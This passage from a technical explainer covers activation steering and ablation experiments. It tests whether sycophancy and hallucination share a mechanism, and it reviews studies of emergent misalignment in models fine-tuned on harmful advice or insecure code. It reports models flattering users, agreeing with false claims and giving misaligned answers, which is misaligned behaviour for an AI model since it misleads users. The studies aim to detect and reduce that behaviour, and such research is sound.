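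Sycophancy and hallucination scores start low in the company's original model, so they can fall further in its fine-tuned model. If subtracting the sycophancy direction doesn't lower hallucination in the original model, the reason may be that the hallucination score was already near its minimum.

### Comparing at equal change in the target trait

Suppose the company wants to know whether fine-tuning strengthened the link between its two traits. It steers both models with the sycophancy direction and gets these hypothetical scores:

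| Strength | Original model: sycophancy | Original model: hallucination | Fine-tuned model: sycophancy | Fine-tuned model: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 24 | 17 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 55 |
| 6 | 40 | 25 | 87 | 59 |

Fine-tuning made the model more responsive to the direction, but a given rise in sycophancy was still accompanied by the same rise in hallucination. At strength 4, sycophancy rises by 10 points and hallucination by 5 in the original model, compared with 20 and 10 in the fine-tuned one. The original model reaches these 20- and 10-point rises at strength 6. Comparing only hallucination at strength 4 would wrongly suggest that the link between the traits had doubled.

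A change of the same number of points can mean something different near the ends of the scale. On a log-odds scale, both 20-point rises in sycophancy are 0.98. Hallucination rises by 0.64 in the original model and 0.40 in the fine-tuned one, so there is still no sign of a stronger link.

The same principle applies when the company compares two directions, two layers or two ways of steering. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods for making models express 500 concepts in text, code and mathematics. They plotted side effects against how strongly the answers expressed the target concept. Comparing methods at the same strength setting would have been meaningless, because the settings ranged from 0.04 for one method to 1,100 for another. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the target effect did.

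No steering method had a stronger target effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. In Gemma-2-2B, prompting raised expression of the concept by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2, and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. Difference in means, at the strength with the best overall score, raised expression by 0.31 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. The company could therefore use a prompt to raise sycophancy by the same 20 points. If hallucination rises as much as it did under steering, damage from steering is an unlikely explanation, though the prompt may affect hallucination in other ways.

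For most of the behaviours Bas and Novak tested, target expression rose and then fell as steering strength increased. When this happens, two very different strengths can give the same target score, so the company should match scores on the rising side of the curve and check that coherence is similar at the matched points.

### Steering nervousness and measuring carelessness

Feng and colleagues scored nervousness and carelessness at four strengths of the nervous vector, which has a cosine of 0.601 with the careless vector. The last column gives the change in carelessness divided by the change in nervousness, both measured from strength 0.

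| Strength of the nervous vector | Nervousness | Carelessness | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 14% |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 | n/a |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 | 24% |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 | 18% |

The researchers report the 18% ratio at strength 2 and conclude that steering remains highly targeted, with a small, predictable side effect. Nervousness did move many more points than carelessness at every strength. The 18% ratio is less meaningful because it depends on the strength. Carelessness rose by 7.7 points in each positive step, while nervousness rose by 32.6 points and then 51.2.

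The change in carelessness as a share of the change in nervousness also depends on the scale used. Carelessness started near its minimum score, where a few points are a large relative change. When the average scores are roughly converted to log-odds, the side effect is not small, since carelessness moved 81% as far as nervousness at strength 1 and 38% as far at strength 2.

The evidence that the side effect is predictable is also limited. The positive cosine correctly predicted its sign. Steering with the nervous and inventive vectors together, each at strength 1, raised carelessness to 11.2, exactly the sum of the baseline and the two separate effects. But the inventive vector alone had raised carelessness by only 0.7 points, so this was an easy test of whether side effects add up.

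That vector is more useful as a control. At strength 1, it raised inventiveness by 25.1 points, not far from the 32.6-point rise in nervousness under the nervous vector. Carelessness rose 11 times as much under the nervous vector, so the side effect seems to depend on the direction of steering and not merely on steering itself. The small drop in carelessness at strength −1 is consistent with this, but it is less than one point and has no reported margin of error.

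A shared mechanism would fit these results, but so would nervousness causing carelessness, a nervous vector that contains part of a separate careless feature, or a judge that scores anxious answers as careless. Steering with the careless vector and scoring nervousness would help distinguish these explanations, but Feng and colleagues don't report that experiment. They also give no coherence scores for the nervous-vector experiment, so it is unclear whether the text was still coherent at strength 2, where nervousness had almost reached its ceiling.

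## How the choice of layer changes the answer

A dose-response curve describes steering at one layer. If the company moves its intervention from layer 8 to layer 20, it has to extract both directions again, and their cosine may no longer be 0.6. Two traits can have almost the same direction at one layer and nearly perpendicular directions 15 layers later, so whether a single-layer test suggests a shared mechanism can depend on the layer tested.

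### Two kinds of agreement that start as one

Vennemeyer and colleagues tracked three behaviours through the layers of several chat models: sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the answer, a model that replies "5" shows sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6, the reply "6" would be genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated compliments to the user, whether or not the user's claim is true. The prompts introduced the user as a mathematics professor so that calling them brilliant for a subtraction would clearly be excessive.

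The researchers built nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple facts such as which country a city is in. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether praise was present. They kept only questions the model could answer without the user's influence. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled answers. Without this filter, a model that agreed out of ignorance would have looked sycophantic.

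In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly rose again from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

In Llama-3.3-70B, sycophantic agreement is harder to distinguish from genuine agreement in early layers than in late ones. Classification using activations from layers 5 to 20 identified disagreement almost perfectly but labelled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine. Using layers 65 to 80 reduced that number to 749.

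The early layers seem to register that an answer repeats the user's claim before later layers register whether the claim is true. A toy model shows how this could produce the two cosines. Let one axis record agreement (1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing) and another record truth (s for a true claim, −s for a false one). If all four combinations are equally common, sycophantic agreement averages (1, −s) and everything else averages (−1/3, s/3). Subtracting and rescaling gives a direction of (1, −s). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (1, s), so the cosine between them is

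(1 − s²)/(1 + s²)

The cosine between the two directions is 0.99 when s = 0.07 and 0.07 when s = 0.93. It falls because the truth signal grows, while both directions keep the whole agreement component. So two directions can be almost perpendicular at a late layer even though one shared variable drives both behaviours.

### Steering the three behaviours

To test for causal separation, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered at each layer and calculated a selectivity ratio, with all changes in percentage points:

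selectivity = change in target behaviour / max(1, largest change in another behaviour)

The denominator is set to at least 1 so that a tiny side effect doesn't inflate the ratio. If the target changes by 30 points and the others by at most 0.2, the selectivity is 30, not 150. A layer counts as selective if the target changes by at least 3 points and the ratio is at least 3. The table gives averages over all layers.

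| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in target | Largest change in another behaviour | Share of selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
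| Qwen3-4B | praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

These averages include layers where steering did almost nothing. In Qwen3-30B, the effects first appeared around layer 20, well after the two agreement directions had started to separate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the direction they share in the early layers controls either behaviour.

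The results for the two kinds of agreement are also less decisive than they look, since a shared mechanism would have produced much the same pattern. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. If a single variable for agreeing with the user drove both, raising it would increase only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and lowering it would reduce mainly genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero. The experiment does show that steering towards sycophancy didn't simply make the model bad at arithmetic, because the steered model still agreed with true claims.

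The evidence on praise is stronger. Sycophantic agreement started near zero, so steering towards praise had room to raise it, but in the two Qwen models this steering changed neither kind of agreement by more than half a point on average. In Llama the side effect was almost 8 points, though praise itself changed five times as much.

A harder test used questions that invite misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, with no knowledge filter, so that both kinds of agreement could rise or fall. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation (false agreement) in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims (genuine agreement) in 6.2%. Adding the sycophantic direction at layer 46 raised false agreement by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Adding the genuine direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and false agreement by 0.9. This is better evidence of separation,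 but the effects are small, and the result for the genuine direction falls just short of both of the study's thresholds.

Another test used conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief for several turns. The sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. The two directions differed much less in how many extra times they made the model reverse its position (0.14 and 0.10, respectively), and neither affected praise.

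Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's directions from the activations and tested whether the other behaviours could still be detected. In later layers, removal made only the targeted behaviour undetectable. In the first ten layers, removing the directions for either kind of agreement also made the other kind harder to detect. They then steered each behaviour after removing the directions of the other two, and the steering was still selective. The detection test shows where the model represents the behaviours, but not what causes them. The steering test has the same floor and ceiling as before.

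The researchers note that they studied only three behaviours, had no realistic benchmark for praise and tested only linear directions in the residual stream. They also used standard chat models, not models in which fine-tuning had increased two of the behaviours together. Their results suggest that forms of sycophancy can be separate before fine-tuning, but the company's fine-tuning might have linked the two traits in its model or increased each one separately.

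### Sycophancy tests at a single layer

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) compared sycophantic agreement with agreement with true statements, both of which started high enough for a large drop to be possible. Buchan used opposing pairs of statements, such as "cats are better than dogs" and its reverse, and counted a model as sycophantic if it agreed with both. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, Buchan extracted a direction for agreement in general and steered away from it. Sycophantic agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%, while agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, started at 96% and fell by only 14%.

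The direction clearly affected both kinds of agreement, but the unequal drops don't prove that the two kinds have separate mechanisms. A model may have a weak preference about cats and dogs and a firm belief about the Earth, so the same change to one shared variable could reverse the first answer but not the second. Buchan accepts that the study's measure of sycophancy may partly reflect how shallow the agreement is. The activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions, yet the steering direction overlapped equally with both.

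Steering at layer 16 also reduced both kinds of agreement, but steering at layer 24 had almost no effect. The activations at layer 24 still predicted whether the model would agree, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.81 at layer 8. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the trait scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for the two behaviours had a cosine of 0.84, and each changed both behaviours about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11, and the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19.

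The results suggest that two behaviours can share a mechanism in one model and be largely separate in another. However, each cosine comes from a single layer, chosen from the middle third of the model because steering there had the greatest effect on the target. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the two kinds of agreement changed almost as much from layer 10 to layer 25 as it did between Gemma and Llama. Some of the difference between Gemma and Llama could therefore come from the choice of layer.

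Separate directions also don't have to come from separate components. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes several modes of sycophancy and finds that two of them have separable representations, but both rely on mechanisms spread across the model, and neither has a dedicated set of attention heads.

### The direction that reads a trait best

Even within one layer, the direction that best detects a trait may not be the one that best steers it.

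Suppose the average activations with and without a trait differ by (1, 1), and that within each group the activations have variance 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The best linear detector divides each difference by its variance, which gives (1, 0.11), so the noisy second axis gets little weight. But if the behaviour depends only on the second axis, steering with this detector has 16% of the effect of an equally long push along the difference in means.

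Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions that runs from the detector to the difference in means:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes the variation within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best detector, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. To compare the directions fairly, the researchers adjusted the steering strength for each direction until all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount.

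The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. For truthfulness, however, the best detector steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. In Gemma, the difference in means steered truthfulness even though it was barely better than chance at detecting it (0.596). For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, and directions between the two steered better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering.

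The best detector and the best steering direction differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer checked.

### The layer that reads a trait best

In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, detection and steering also change differently with depth. The table gives their results for four of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, counted from 0. Detection is the AUROC of the best direction at that layer, and steering is the effect of steering with the difference in means. The two steering columns use different units, so values are comparable only within a column.

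| Layer | Truthfulness: detection | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: detection | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.974 | 1.065 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Truthfulness is almost as easy to detect at layer 28 as at layer 10, but steering it at layer 28 has practically no effect. Gentler steering doesn't explain the decline, because the researchers allowed a larger side effect on neutral text at layer 28. Sentiment, by contrast, responds most strongly at layer 28. If these were the two traits being tested, no single layer would be best for both. In a test at layer 28, steering along the truthfulness direction could leave sentiment unchanged simply because it doesn't affect anything much at that layer.

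In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap for emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They measured reading by how well detectors trained on one type of input recognised the same emotions in another. They measured steering by adding an emotion direction while the model generated text, then scoring the text with a separate classifier.

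| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In the Qwen model, researchers steered three emotions at each of the 28 layers and generated 16,800 answers. Steering had the strongest effect at layer 18 for joy, layer 17 for anger and layer 20 for sadness. It had almost no effect near the first or last layers. The researchers suggest that the model's next word is already determined by layer 27. Words for the target emotion typically entered the model's 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23, shortly after the best layers for steering.

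Adding the joy direction at layer 18 alone raised the probability of joy by 0.152, about seven times the 0.021 increase from adding it only at layer 27, the best reading layer. The paper's headline figure, that steering in the right zone works 26 times as well as steering at the best reading layer, compares layer 27 alone with four layers steered at once, which raised the probability by 0.549. Both ratios are uncertain because the effect at layer 27 was no larger than that of a random direction.

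Reading and steering were correlated across layers, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.55 in the three models, so none met the researchers' criterion of a correlation below 0.30. The finding depends on their alternative criterion, a gap of at least five layers between the best layer for reading and the best layer for steering. In MiniCPM, steering at four layers together had no detectable effect on joy, so its best steering layer means little.

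Other evidence suggests that reading can be a useful guide to the right layer. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models. At each layer, they measured how far apart examples with and without the behaviour were along the difference in means:

d' = distance between the two averages / typical spread within each group

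In multiple-choice tests, steering at the layer with the highest d' achieved a median of 83% of the improvement possible at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d' raised this to 97%. With open-ended answers, the figures were 89% and 100% when the researchers averaged activations over the whole response. When they used activations from only the last token, the layer with the highest d' achieved 33%.

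These results conflict with the others less than they seem to. The researchers measure d' along the same direction they then add, whereas Wang and colleagues use separately trained detectors. Hundia and colleagues also left out the first ten layers, where steering tends to be weak. Even a measure that perfectly predicted where sycophancy steering works best wouldn't show whether steering there also affects hallucination.

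The result also depends on the type of test. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions for the Big Five traits detected personality well in Llama 3.3 70B and reliably steered its forced-choice answers, but had little influence on its open-ended answers.

### A readable variable that doesn't control behaviour

People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less after one they have settled, a pattern behavioural economists call the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked whether Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between paper and settled losses, and whether that representation affects how much it bets.

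A difference in means at layer 18 was computed from 756 pairs of prompts, each with a paper version and a settled version. In new pairs, the settled version had the higher projection onto this difference 91.1% of the time, and 80.6% of the time when the prompts also asked the model to choose a bet or an investment risk. The distinction was therefore clearly readable at that layer.

At first the projection also seemed to predict behaviour. Bets were 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, for each standard deviation increase in the projection. After controlling for features of the prompts, such as their subject and the amounts involved, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. The correlation between the company's two trait scores could shrink in the same way if both scores depend on the topic of the question.

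Steering gave no sign of controlling the bet. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean bet rose by 7.24 francs at strength 50, but it rose by 11.80 francs at −50. The same split as before gives a symmetric part of 9.52 francs and a reversing part of −2.28, so most of the average change didn't depend on the sign of the steering.

The researchers steered at only one layer and at the final token, so the direction might work elsewhere, and they recommend trying layers 14 to 22. It had a slight effect when the model labeled a scenario as "paper" or "settled", though some of those prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice. Still, a company that measured only the activations could easily have concluded that this variable drove the bets.

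For the company's two traits, a cosine of 0.6 at layer 27, the best layer for reading them, may therefore be weak evidence of a shared cause. Both directions could be easy to read at that layer but have no influence there. A low cosine would be equally inconclusive, because the two traits could still depend on a shared variable from layer 12.

### Varying the steering layer and the reading layer

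The company can learn more by choosing the two layers separately. It adds the sycophancy direction a at one layer and records the projection on the hallucination direction b at every later layer. Then it swaps the two directions and repeats the test. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, but each steered run provides the readings for all later layers, so the pairs don't each need their own run.

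A useful summary is the ratio

R = rise in the later hallucination projection after adding a / rise after adding b

At the steering layer itself, R is the cosine, 0.6. For later layers, the earlier split a = 0.6b + 0.8u gives, for small pushes,

R = 0.6 + 0.8 × (effect of u / effect of b)

Suppose adding the hallucination direction b at layer 12 raises the hallucination projection at layer 20 by 5. If adding the sycophancy direction a raises it by 3, R is still 0.6, and the layers in between have passed on only the original overlap. If adding a raises it by 1, those layers have cancelled most of the overlap. If adding a raises it by 4.5, they have turned more of the sycophancy direction into a hallucination signal. Ong and colleagues' forecasting map estimates the effect of these layers from ordinary text, while the sweep measures it directly.

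The company should take these readings on the same fixed answer, fed to both the steered and unsteered models. Otherwise the steered model may make up more claims, and the hallucination projection will rise because the text has changed. If the projection rises only when the model writes its own answer, the two traits are probably linked through the text, as they would be if sycophancy caused hallucination.

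Projections don't measure behaviour, so the company also needs to score both traits for every steering layer. Suppose steering at layer 10 with either direction raises both traits, but at layer 20 each direction raises only its own trait. Then the traits probably share an early variable that feeds two separate later processes. To check whether fine-tuning changed that variable, the company can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and compare their activations layer by layer. If the activations barely differ before layer 20, a change in the shared variable at layer 10 can't explain why both traits rose.

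The two traits may respond best at different layers. For Qwen2.5-7B, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) lists layer 20 for steering sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination, but for two Llama models it lists layer 16 for both traits. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of the same Qwen model and found that layer 20 was best for eight of their ten personality vectors.

Steering each trait at its own best layer can hide a shared mechanism. If a shared variable acts at layer 18, steering hallucination at layer 16 can still change it, but steering sycophancy at layer 20 is too late to do so. The company should therefore measure all four effects (each direction on each trait) at the same layer, and repeat this at several layers. As before, it should compare layers using steering strengths that raise the target trait by the same amount.

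### Choosing a layer without choosing the result

Testing many layers gives researchers many chances to find the result they hope for. Suppose sycophancy steering has no effect on hallucination at any of 22 layers, and the test at each layer has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²² = 68%. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%. Researchers who hope to show that the traits are separate can just as easily pick the layer with the smallest side effect.

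Hundia and colleagues used a safer procedure. They computed their directions from one set of examples, chose the layer and strength on a second set, and reported results on a third. For open-ended answers, they also excluded any setting where more than 3 of 32 answers were not fluent. The company could follow the same procedure. Like Baez and colleagues, it could choose layers by the effect on the target trait, and it could do this before looking at the other trait.

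The company should still report the results for every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues report the share of layers that are selective, which is more informative than their highest selectivity ratio because that ratio could come from one unusual layer. But the share counts a layer as unselective both when steering does nothing and when it changes several behaviours at once. The company should count these cases separately because they have very different implications for it.

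The company should choose the layer for each random control the same way it does for the sycophancy direction. If the sycophancy direction's largest effect on hallucination across 22 layers is 12 points, the company should compare that with each random direction's largest effect across the same 22 layers.

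## Removing one trait's direction from a fine-tuned model

Steering the original model shows whether the sycophancy direction can raise hallucination, but not whether fine-tuning raised it that way. Many mechanisms may cause a model to invent facts, and fine-tuning may hardly have moved the model along this direction. To find out whether the rise in hallucination from 15 to 45 depends on the sycophancy direction, the company has to remove that direction's contribution from the fine-tuned model and measure how much of the rise remains.

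### Zero, the mean or the value before fine-tuning

The common kinds of ablation have one form. For a unit vector a,

h' = h + (r − h·a)a

The projection on a is then r, a reference value that the researcher chooses. With r = 0, this is ordinary ablation.

Suppose the average projection on the sycophancy direction was 8 in the original model and is 12 in the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning added 4 units, but zeroing the projection removes all 12. Neither version normally produces a projection of 0, so the model's behaviour there is weak evidence of what fine-tuning changed. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this objection for refusal, arguing that the level of the behaviour is unpredictable when the projection is near zero. The paper proposes setting the projection to its average over examples without refusal, which corresponds to a known level of the behaviour.

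Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They worked with pairs of true and false statements. A component's normal activation is a dose of +1, its activation on the opposite statement is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If the company places its fine-tuned model at +1 and its original model at −1, the midpoint is 10 and the dose is

λ = (r − 10)/2

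Zeroing the model's component along the trait's direction is equivalent to steering by −5. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, steering effects were close to linear between +1 and −1 and levelled off beyond −1, so results at −5 would be a poor guide to the effect of the 4 units.

An average is a less extreme replacement, but the company has to choose the right average. The average over the fine-tuned model's own answers is 12. Using it removes the variation from prompt to prompt but keeps the 4 units that fine-tuning added. If fine-tuning raised hallucination through a constant shift along a, this ablation would have no effect.

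The company can answer its question most directly by setting the fine-tuned model's projection onto the trait's direction to its value before fine-tuning. To do this, it runs both models on the same text and, at every token, replaces the fine-tuned model's projection with the original model's. It should do this at several layers, since later layers could otherwise add the change back.

| Replacement | Value in the example | What it removes |
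|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | the shift, the variation between prompts and the 8 units that were there before |
| average in the fine-tuned model | 12 | the variation between prompts |
| average in the original model | 8 | the shift and the variation |
| original model's value on the same text | 8 on average | only what fine-tuning changed along a |

### The share of the rise removed

Let B be the hallucination score. The share of its rise that depends on the direction is

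share removed = (B after fine-tuning − B after restoring a) / (B after fine-tuning − B before fine-tuning)

If restoring the sycophancy direction to its earlier value lowers hallucination from 45 to 24, the share is (45 − 24)/(45 − 15) = 21/30, or 70%.

The company should also calculate the share removed for sycophancy. If sycophancy falls from 60 to 32, the share removed is 28/40, also 70%, and the vector may capture most of a variable that drives both traits. If sycophancy falls back to 20 while hallucination stops at 24, the last 9 points of hallucination probably have another source.

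Two studies of emergent misalignment used zero ablation on a single trait and found comparable effects. Nadaf extracted a small subspace from the original model and removed it from a finished fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B. This reduced misalignment by 36.0% (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%), while removing a random subspace raised it by 1.6%. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied Qwen2.5-32B trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction in a band of layers lowered the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%.

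In both cases, a good part of the behaviour survived. Nadaf points out that what remained could come from other routes to misalignment or from an ablation that was too weak, and that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the share leaves out

The overlap between a and the hallucination direction b could by itself produce the company's 70%. Subtracting 4 units along a also lowers the projection on b by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and if b drives hallucination, the hallucination score will fall. The earlier split a = 0.6b + 0.8u gives a way to test this. Subtracting 5u lowers the projection on a by the same 5 × 0.8 = 4 units but leaves the projection on b unchanged. If hallucination still falls by about 21 points, the overlap with b isn't the reason. If it doesn't fall, the original drop came from lowering the projection on b, which is consistent with either a shared mechanism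 or two mixed vectors.

General damage to the model could also lower the hallucination score. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment to 3.1% by ablating at every layer, but fewer answers were coherent. A random control helps only if it disturbs the model as much as ablating a does. Zeroing a random direction removes very little, because activations have only small components along most directions. Nadaf acknowledges that the random subspace in the study's training experiment was not matched in this respect. The company should therefore subtract 4 units along each random direction. If that lowers hallucination by 6 points on average, only 15 of the 21 points are specific to a, and the share drops to 50%.

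Interactions can make the shares add up to more or less than 100%. Suppose fine-tuning made the model more eager to please and less careful about facts. If hallucination rises only when both changes are present, restoring either one removes the whole rise, and the shares add up to 200%. If either change is enough to cause the whole rise, the rise disappears only when both are restored, and the shares add up to 0%. The company should therefore restore a alone, b alone, and then both. It should also copy the 4 units into the original model, which would not increase hallucination if both changes are needed.

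Fine-tuning can also change how later layers respond to a direction. Suppose the projection onto the direction is x = 5 both before and after fine-tuning, but the hallucination score changes from 5 + 2x to 5 + 8x, rising from 15 to 45. Restoring x to its original value removes 0% of the rise because x never changed. Setting x to zero lowers the score from 45 to 5, a drop equal to 133% of the rise. The fine-tuned model's score depends on this direction, but the rise wasn't caused by a change in x.

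### One misalignment direction or several

The closest ablation experiments are on emergent misalignment, so they compare one trait across several fine-tuned models rather than two traits in one model. They still show how a researcher can use a direction taken from another fine-tuned model, and how the result can mislead.

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues argued that models misaligned by different datasets converge on nearly the same direction. Most of the cosine similarities between the directions were above 0.8, and the researchers could suppress misalignment in one fine-tuned model using a direction from another.

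Li and colleagues dispute how far this extends. In Olmo-3.1-32B, they found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. The form of the data seems to explain part of the gap. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from a chat dataset of unpopular aesthetic tastes. Its cosine was only 0.46 with the direction from the same medical advice rewritten as code, and −0.12 with the direction from the aesthetic tastes rewritten as code.

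They also ablated directions at layer 32 of the Olmo model trained on medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned and coherent answers |
|---|---|
| none | 4.48% |
| the model's own | 1.30% |
| from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

Removing the code direction from the medical model more than tripled the misalignment it was expected to reduce. This may be because the removal set the activations' projection on that direction to zero. If the projection was −4, for example, setting it to zero would add 4 units of the code direction. Restoring the projection to its value before fine-tuning would test this explanation. The published comparison doesn't include removing a random direction, so some of the increase could come from disturbing layer 32 along any direction.

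Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar test in Qwen2.5-32B. The direction from insecure code again failed to remove the misalignment caused by medical advice.

The geometry of the vectors complicates the explanation by data format, however. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and these dominant directions can make unrelated vectors look similar. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in all directions. The cosine between the financial and sports advice vectors dropped from 0.57 to 0.04. The most similar pair was now code and medical advice, at 0.27, even though their formats differ. Retraining on the same code with a different random seed gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so the vectors from different datasets were far from identical.

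Li and colleagues confirm the high similarity for datasets in advice or chat form. They reject only the claim that every dataset shares a single direction, and the two failed transfers from code support them. Fine-tunes with different directions may still use some of the same weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting weights identified from one harmful dataset, before any fine-tuning, often reduced the misalignment that fine-tuning on another dataset later caused.

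### Three fine-tunes with three attention heads in common

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components instead of a shared direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each model, they computed a misalignment direction v at layer 23 as the difference in means over 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers.

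To find the attention heads that matter, they ran the original model and replaced one head's output with the output of the same head in a fine-tuned model. They then measured how far this turned the activation at the end of the prompt towards v:

restoration = cos(h with the fine-tuned head, v) − cos(h without it, v)

They repeated this for all 368 heads before layer 23 and kept the top five for each fine-tune. Three heads appeared on all three lists, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. Three random lists of five would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. This comparison overstates the result, though, because directions built from the same text tend to agree, and the researchers computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had generated.

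The causal test doesn't depend on that agreement. As each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, the researchers ran the original model on the same text and replaced the outputs of the five selected heads with the original model's. This restores the value from before fine-tuning, as the company would do for a direction. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.

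| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Ten random sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

If the original model gives no misaligned answers to these prompts, the shares of misalignment removed are 41%, 75% and 73%. In each fine-tune, the selected set reduced misalignment more than all ten random sets did. Rank alone gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, per model. The size of the gaps between the selected and random sets is stronger evidence. They are 10.6, 42.8 and 31.5 percentage points, and all three 95% intervals exclude zero, though the medical one (1.7 to 20.2) only just does. Each rate comes from nine prompts with 16 answers each.

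Damage to the models doesn't explain the reductions. All three models gave coherent answers more often after the replacement, and their scores on a 30-question mathematics test changed by at most one question.

The researchers also zeroed the selected heads and used a different measure on ten other prompts. This measure, S, is the model's average log-probability per token for a fixed misaligned answer minus that for a fixed aligned one. Fine-tuning had raised S by about 0.29 in each model. Zeroing the heads lowered it by 0.066 in the medical model, 0.148 in the financial one and 0.110 in the sports one, or about 23% to 50% of the rise. Zeroing a random set of heads lowered it by at most 0.017.

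Finally, they moved the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tune, the donor, into another. The share of the heads' effect that the donor recovers is

recovery = (S with the donor's heads − S with the original model's heads) / (S with its own heads − S with the original model's heads)

In the financial model, S averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's. S was therefore 0.070 higher with the medical model's heads than with the original model's, which is 58% of the 0.120 difference between the financial model's own heads and the original's. The average of the percentages calculated for each prompt was 59%, the lowest of the six transfers. The highest was 119%, from the sports model to the medical one.

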